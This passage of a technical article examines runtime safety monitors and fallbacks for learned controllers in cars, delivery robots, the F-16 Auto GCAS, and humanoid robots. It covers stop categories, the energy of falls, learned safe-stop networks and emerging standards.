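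The safety layer can also send an obstacle's position to the learned stack, which can then try to plan a way round it before the brakes come on. TransFuser++ has no input for such a message, so the team tested this with another planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs despite an obstacle in its lane that the planner had initially missed. A VLN policy that accepts only images and an instruction would also have no input for the obstacle's position.

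A low accident rate for a production car with a learned stack and a conventional safety stack could mean that the safety stack works well or that the learned stack seldom needs correction. To tell which, an assessor would need, besides the accident record, a log of every override, the share that were unnecessary, and the cases in which the safety stack should have acted but did not.

### A delivery robot that must stay near its path

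Jäger and colleagues use two fallbacks that steer a wheeled robot instead of stopping it. The robot is meant to deliver parcels along pavements and must stay within 1 m of a planned path. Both fallbacks are versions of a conventional path-following program. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more situations, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner.

Before the robot drives, a computer calculates the combinations of sideways error and heading from which each fallback can return to the path without the sideways error exceeding 1 m. This takes about 100 minutes per fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor predicts the robot's position a short time ahead and checks whether any fallback could still recover from there, given the curve of the path. If none could, a fallback takes over before the robot gets there.

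The team first simulated the robot with the equations used in the proof and reversed the controller's steering for three seconds in each run. The monitor looked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path.

The same setting failed badly on the physical robot. The table combines results from tests with injected faults, covering three path curvatures and three choices of fallback (either one alone, or both).

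| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip and motor response time. When the monitor predicted only a short time ahead, the robot could already be beyond recovery by the time the fallback took effect. Predicting further ahead solved the problem in these tests, but the researchers found the necessary look-ahead time by trial, so the safety claim now depends on the tests as well as the proof. The tests produced no violations in 70 interventions, which puts the violation rate below about 4% per intervention at 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding slip and motor delays to the equations so that they can derive the look-ahead time instead.

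All three violations at 0.50 seconds occurred when the monitor could use both fallbacks, and the team traces them to switching directly to the faster one. Each fallback alone had stayed within the limit. An assessor would therefore have to examine the switching as well as each fallback.

The monitor also intervened 129 times at 0.50 seconds, although the team injected at most 90 faults in each row (five to ten per setting). Some interventions were probably repeated responses to the same fault, and at least one was a false alarm caused by a jump in the planned path.

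Finally, the team replaced the faulty controller with a neural network trained to imitate manual driving. In three runs on an urban test track, with the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The fallback acted three times in total, for about a second at most, not counting interventions at the start and end of the route. Because the network rarely made a serious mistake, these runs test the fallback less well than the injected faults did. They mainly show that the monitor interferes little with a competent controller.

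The monitor's calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period. For a safety function, the maker would still need to prove an upper limit on the calculation time, since the longest measured run took more than 100 times the average.

### Protecting the whole mission

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task, for example by skipping a delivery. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor to cover the task. Its simulated car has to pass set checkpoints, keep out of restricted zones and reach its goal with limited fuel. The monitor predicts the car's next few states under each command. If any of them is unsafe or would make the mission impossible to finish, a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

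In 108 runs per method with faulty mission commands, the car completed 44% of missions without a monitor, 44% with an ordinary Simplex monitor and 73% with the mission monitor. It is unsurprising that the ordinary monitor didn't raise the completion rate, because it checks only for immediate driving hazards. The share of runs with a restricted-zone violation fell from 31% to 15%.

The benefit was larger with a learned controller. Tsai and Hariri used a network that another developer had trained to drive on a simulated motorway, and did not retrain it for missions. Over 36 runs per method, the network completed 28% of missions without a monitor, 25% with the ordinary monitor and 75% with the mission monitor.

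Predicting further ahead reduced the number of interventions. The fallback acted 16.8 times per run with a one-step prediction and 5.2 times with a four-step prediction, while the share of missions the car completed rose from 52% to 72%. The one-step monitor often detected a problem only when the mission was already hard to rescue. The four-step monitor still rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without faults.

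The remaining failures came mainly from the fallback. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback took over but could not prevent the mission from failing. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving safety limit, such as the minimum distance from another vehicle. Dense traffic was a factor in 21. Slowing down in lane is a sensible rule, but nobody has proved that it keeps the car safe in heavy traffic, so the car could lack a reliable response even when the monitor detected a problem.

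### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots, has the longest service record among these systems. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two such crashes in late 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system. One pilot became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico, and the other lost his bearings while approaching a runway.

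According to Edwards AFB, a US Air Force flight-test base, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. As soon as the predicted path touches that profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units. If those recoveries are typical of the ones needed in service, the system fails in fewer than about 0.18% of recoveries, or one in 560, at 95% confidence. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft since 2014, most recently in July 2020.

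These saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require the number of crashes it should have prevented. The saves do not show how often it pulled up unnecessarily.

### Why the sky is easier than a warehouse

Auto GCAS uses a stored database of ground elevations, according to SOFREP, a military news site, so it does not have to recognise obstacles. It still has to determine the aircraft's own position and motion. Unlike the ground, people in a warehouse move, and a map cannot show where they will be standing in ten seconds.

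The space above the aircraft is usually empty, so one manoeuvre works almost everywhere, but a robot that swerves away from one person may hit another.

The necessary margin is also fairly easy to calculate. Suppose an F-16 flies at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive. Of the 5 G in the pull-up, about 1 G counteracts the aircraft's weight, and the other 4 G bend its path upwards. At constant speed, the aircraft loses about 210 m of height before it levels out. If it first takes a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 m. The recovery must therefore start at least 340 m above the ground, plus an allowance for errors in the map and the measured position.

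Other aircraft are harder to avoid because they move and are not on any map. The same developers have built a system to prevent mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that a gap in the data link was the only technical problem preventing its introduction. The US defence department expected the combined system to save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040, counting only F-16s and F-35s.

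A warehouse can use the same approach for hazards that stay in place. The warehouse robot's scanner cannot detect the edge of a loading dock, but the edge never moves. A monitor with a verified map and a reliable position measurement could stop the robot before it reached the edge, whatever the navigation policy commanded. The robot would still need a sensor to detect people and pallets.

Auto GCAS would have to act more often if a learned controller replaced the pilot, because trained pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. If the controller needed one recovery per flight, a failure rate at the upper limit of one in 560 would mean a crash about every 560 flights. Although the system had no failures in flight tests, there would then be too few tests to justify relying on it.

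### The cases compared

The table compares the cases on the same four measures. "Shared data" means information that both the monitor and the learned controller use.

| Case | Violations that remained | How often the fallback acted | Effect on the task | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex, CARLA | 0 collisions in 20 runs | Full stop in 19 runs | With obstacle beside lane, completion fell from 100% to 10% | LiDAR |
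| Synergistic Simplex, CARLA | 0 collisions in 20 runs | Full stop in 13 runs | With obstacle beside lane, completion fell from 100% to 70% | LiDAR and learned lane boundaries |
| Delivery robot, injected faults, 0.75 s look-ahead | 0 in 70 interventions | 70 times | Not measured | Position estimate |
| Delivery robot, learned controller | 0 in 3 runs | 3 times | Not measured | Position estimate |
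| Mission monitor, learned controller | Restricted-zone violations in 17% of runs | 7.3 times per run | Completion rose from 28% to 75% | Simulator's vehicle data |
| Auto GCAS, flight tests | 0 failures in 1,670 recoveries | About 16 times per flight | Not given | None, since a human pilot flies |

The cases without violations all involved stationary hazards, such as a parked car, a fixed path or the ground. The mission study is the only one with dense moving traffic, and it had by far the most violations. The legged robots also did best in trials without moving people. A maker whose robot shares aisles with pedestrians therefore cannot assume that it would match these near-perfect records.

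The figures for lost performance depend heavily on how each system was tested. Perception Simplex completed only one route in ten, partly because each run ended at the first full stop, whereas a real car could wait or let its driver take over. Auto GCAS activated about 16 times per flight because the test pilots were trying to trigger it.

None of the tests with a learned controller gave the monitor its own sensor. The injected faults affected detections or commands after the sensors had delivered correct data. Synergistic Simplex explicitly assumes that no sensor fails, and an error in the delivery robot's position estimate would affect both its controller and its monitor. A certified scanner separate from the policy's camera removes this weakness, so the warehouse robot's simple protective stop is less vulnerable in this respect than the more elaborate designs.

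## What can the fallback do when stopping is not safe?

The warehouse robot's protective stop cuts power to the wheels, and the robot can then rest on them indefinitely. A humanoid that loses power in the same aisle falls over, possibly onto the person nearby. The caged G1's fallback is a command for zero velocity, which prevents a fall only if the robot can stand still when it receives that command.

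### The three stop categories

The three stop categories come from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The table follows the wording in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and its last column applies each category to a humanoid.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Result for a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Off | Falls |
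| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses power | Off | Falls at the end, unless it has sat down first |
| 2 | Brakes under control | On | Stands while its balance controller works |

Most robot safety functions end in Category 0 or 1, because a stopped machine without power usually stays still even if its computer crashes. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor maker, designers may not use Category 2 to shut a machine down when there is danger. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice to the risk assessment. In practice, an emergency stop ends with the power off, while a protective stop may leave it on if a separate safety function monitors whether the machine stays still.

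### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study, calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". In Siemens' standard emergency stop, two contactors cut the power and contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour (PFH) to a total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which is low enough for PL e. The team then built a work cell around a G1 humanoid with a certified light curtain and safety controller. This cell uses a wireless message and the robot's own balance controller instead of the contactors. Nobody has a PFH for the balance controller, so the whole chain has none either.

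Locking the joints doesn't help. According to the project page for *AI-SafeHumanRobot* at RPTU, a German university, sudden braking would turn the robot into a "standing pendulum" that topples uncontrollably.

Balancing also changes which faults are dangerous. A crashed computer or dead battery only stops a wheeled robot, so it does not count toward the PFH, but it makes a humanoid fall. Suppose the battery, computer and motor drives have a combined failure rate of one per 10,000 hours. In continuous operation, the wheeled robot would stop, or the humanoid would fall, about once a year. If every fall counted as dangerous, the humanoid's rate of dangerous failures would be 100 times the PL d ceiling. A second channel that can also cut the power makes such falls more likely. A humanoid also needs spare channels that keep it standing.

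A walking robot also has to take at least one more step to stop. The simplest model of walking treats the robot as a mass on a weightless leg. To come to rest, it has to put its foot down at a distance x ahead of its centre of mass:

x = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². With h = 0.9 m, x is 0.30 m at 1 m/s but 0.91 m at 3 m/s, so a fast robot may need several steps to stop. Stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

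The Siemens team measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the G1 to stop and gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain, assuming the usual wireless delay. With the longest delay the system allows before it treats the link as lost, the total is about 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes, covers 2.0 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell.

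The team also interrupted communication 12 times, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. With so few trials, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%. The study tentatively classes this as a Category 1 stop, but Category 2 fits better because the robot needs power to remain standing.

### The energy of a fall

Consider a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. If it falls and its centre of mass drops all the way to the floor, gravity releases:

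E = m × g × h = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 J

The true figure is somewhat lower, because a fallen robot's centre of mass is still several centimetres above the floor. For comparison, the 600 kg warehouse robot has 675 J of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s. A humanoid standing still can therefore release nearly as much energy by falling as a moving vehicle ten times as heavy has.

The energy of the fall limits the harm it can do but does not predict an injury. Most of the energy may go into the floor. If a single contact absorbed all 530 J, the average force would be 10,600 N for a contact that gives way by 5 cm and 2,650 N for one that gives way by 20 cm. The outcome also depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the body and whether the person is trapped against something hard.

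Different parts of a falling robot also move at different speeds. If the robot topples like a stiff, uniform pole 1.8 m long, its head hits the floor at about 7.3 m/s, whereas an object dropped from half that height, 0.9 m, lands at 4.2 m/s.

The force of a fall can vary widely, even for a single robot model. In the simulated falls in *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the peak impact force of a G1 that went limp averaged 3,138 N, with a standard deviation of 2,575 N.

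### Sitting, distance, weight and wheels

Sitting or crouching allows a true Category 1 stop if the robot can hold the final posture without power. If it lowers the centre of mass to 0.4 m, a later fall also releases only about 235 J. Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, uses this approach. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the robot monitors for people and responds by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". But the robot has to balance while it sits down, so this fallback is useless if the balance controller has already failed.

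Stopping partway through a task can create its own hazards, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety*. The article recommends that engineers define approved ways to end each action and test them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. For a humanoid, the tests should include moments when it is mid-step and carrying a heavy load.

Keeping people at a distance protects them even when the controller fails. The distance has to include the length of the falling robot. For the 1.8 m robot and the 1.3-second stop, it is 2.0 m for the person's approach plus 1.8 m for the fall, or 3.8 m before counting the robot's own travel. Few warehouse aisles are that wide.

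A lighter, shorter robot releases less energy when it falls. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.6 m releases about 177 J, a third of the earlier figure. However, any load it carries adds energy. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), which adds about 200 J when held at a height of 0.9 m.

The most reliable remedy is a base that stands without power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk than similar robots on wheels. Some makers prefer wheels. Popa's *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (2026) covers one of them, Genesis AI, and its wheeled robot Eno.

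Wheels do not rule out a fall, because a tall robot can tip forwards if it brakes harder than:

a = g × b / h

Here b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels. With b = 0.25 m and h = 0.9 m, the limit is 2.7 m/s². The warehouse robot's braking at 1.5 m/s² would be safe on this base, but the 5 m/s² in the earlier safety-filter example would not.

### When the fallback is also a neural network

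Runtime assurance relies on a verified fallback, but on many humanoids the controller that keeps the robot upright is learned, so it may need a fallback of its own. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes such a controller for Digit.

Balance is nevertheless an easier case than navigation. The inputs are measured quantities such as joint angles and tilt, so engineers can specify "come to rest upright from these states". The balance controller can also stay the same when the maker retrains the navigation policy, so evidence about it remains valid for longer. Engineers still cannot prove that the controller meets such a specification, because the number of possible states is enormous and the forces change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

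*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fallback, a network trained to stop a simulated G1 using 93 measurements from the robot's body. The network stopped the robot safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, which were taken from recordings of human movement not used in training. Its limit was about 2 to 3 m/s. For the kind of walking and running it had practised, 2.1% of stops ended in a fall, which at four stops an hour is about one fall every 12 hours.

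Two further networks predict whether a stop is still possible. One estimates the probability that it will succeed, and the other estimates how close the robot is to an unrecoverable state. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates are favourable for five control steps in a row (0.1 seconds), and otherwise goes limp.

In a test of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall. The check wrongly approved 31 of these and rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If the robot went limp after every rejection, it would fall or collapse 2,288 times instead of 797. The check therefore makes people safer only if a limp collapse is much less dangerous than a failed stop. Long and colleagues regard going limp as a placeholder for a better way of falling.

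The team tested the stop on a real G1 with five movements of increasing difficulty, 30 times each. It failed 3, 1, 1, 1 and 28 times, respectively. The team had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the networks' own outputs, which weakens the result as a check on those networks.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a similar monitor for a G1 that moves objects from a conveyor. In five new runs on the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail and 70.0% of those from which it would succeed. In simulation, many of the dangerous states were dangerous because the robot's arms hit something as it returned to its standard posture, not because it fell.

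Floor friction also mattered. When the team raised it in the simulation, the monitor recognised 74.7% of dangerous states, down from 88.8%. With more grip, the feet could not slide slightly during a hard stop, so the robot tipped over them instead.

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor satisfies SIL 2 at a stricter threshold, where it recognised over 99% of dangerous states in simulation. That figure resembles IEC 61508's SIL 2 limit on failures per demand, which applies to functions needed no more than once a year. A robot working among people needs its stop far more often, so the limit on failures per hour applies, and prediction accuracy alone does not show that the robot meets it. At the stricter threshold, the monitor also classed 38% of safe states as dangerous.

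The German project involving RPTU aims to make the balance controller part of a safety-rated system. Its targets are a computer that can be certified to SIL 3 and PL e, human detection at SIL 2 and PL d, and safe control of more than 50 joints. The research institute Fraunhofer IESE is developing the certification process. The project also plans to use vision-language-action models to choose safe behaviour, and these models would need their own safety evidence even on a certified computer.

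### Predicting and softening a fall

A robot that can no longer stay upright can still fall more gently. Meng and colleagues trained one network to detect an unavoidable fall and another to control the robot during the fall. In simulation, the first network gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning. A person who reacted instantly and walked at 1.6 m/s would get only 0.66 m away in that time.

The predictor raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states. At 50 predictions a second, that would mean 108 false alarms an hour. Normal walking would probably cause fewer, because the test included many deliberate disturbances, and the predictor raised none when the team gently pushed the real robot. Still, each false alarm could make a stable robot deliberately drop to the floor.

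In simulation, the average peak contact force in the trained falls was 1,279 N, 68.3% less than when the walking controller kept running and 59% less than when the robot went limp. On the real G1, the measured impulse was 22.1% lower than in a limp fall.

These figures describe protection for the robot. The training penalised force on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as force on the torso, thighs and elbows, so the robot learned to land on its hard parts. The robot cannot detect a person underneath it, and the method works only on nearly flat floors. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to limit damage to the robot, and notes that rigid metal bodies absorb impacts poorly. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines preventing falls, softening them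 and getting up again in one learned policy. A fallback for shared workspaces would have to be trained and tested on where the robot lands relative to people.

### ISO 25785-1 and the first products

ISO is preparing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO, it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes robots with two or four legs and those that balance on wheels. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots that an operator steers continuously, exoskeletons or household robots. Part 2 will cover complete applications.

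Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. In June 2026, Part 1 was a committee draft open for consultation, so its requirements could still change. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* dates the start of a parallel European edition to January 2026. Separately, an IEEE study group has called for measures of stability, test methods and standards for how robots respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report.

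Products are coming out before the standard. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier Digit fell when it lost contact with its external safety controller. Agility then put a safety controller on the robot and added a Category 1 stop, but still kept Digit behind barriers. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard safety controller provides functions at PL d. A rating for the electronics that trigger a stop does not by itself cover a learned controller that has to keep the robot upright during the stop.

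Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without barriers and plans to ship it in 2027. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a supervisor will also be able to stop the robot with a handheld device from another company, FORT Robotics. The device gives people an independent way to order a stop, but Digit still has to balance well enough to carry it out.
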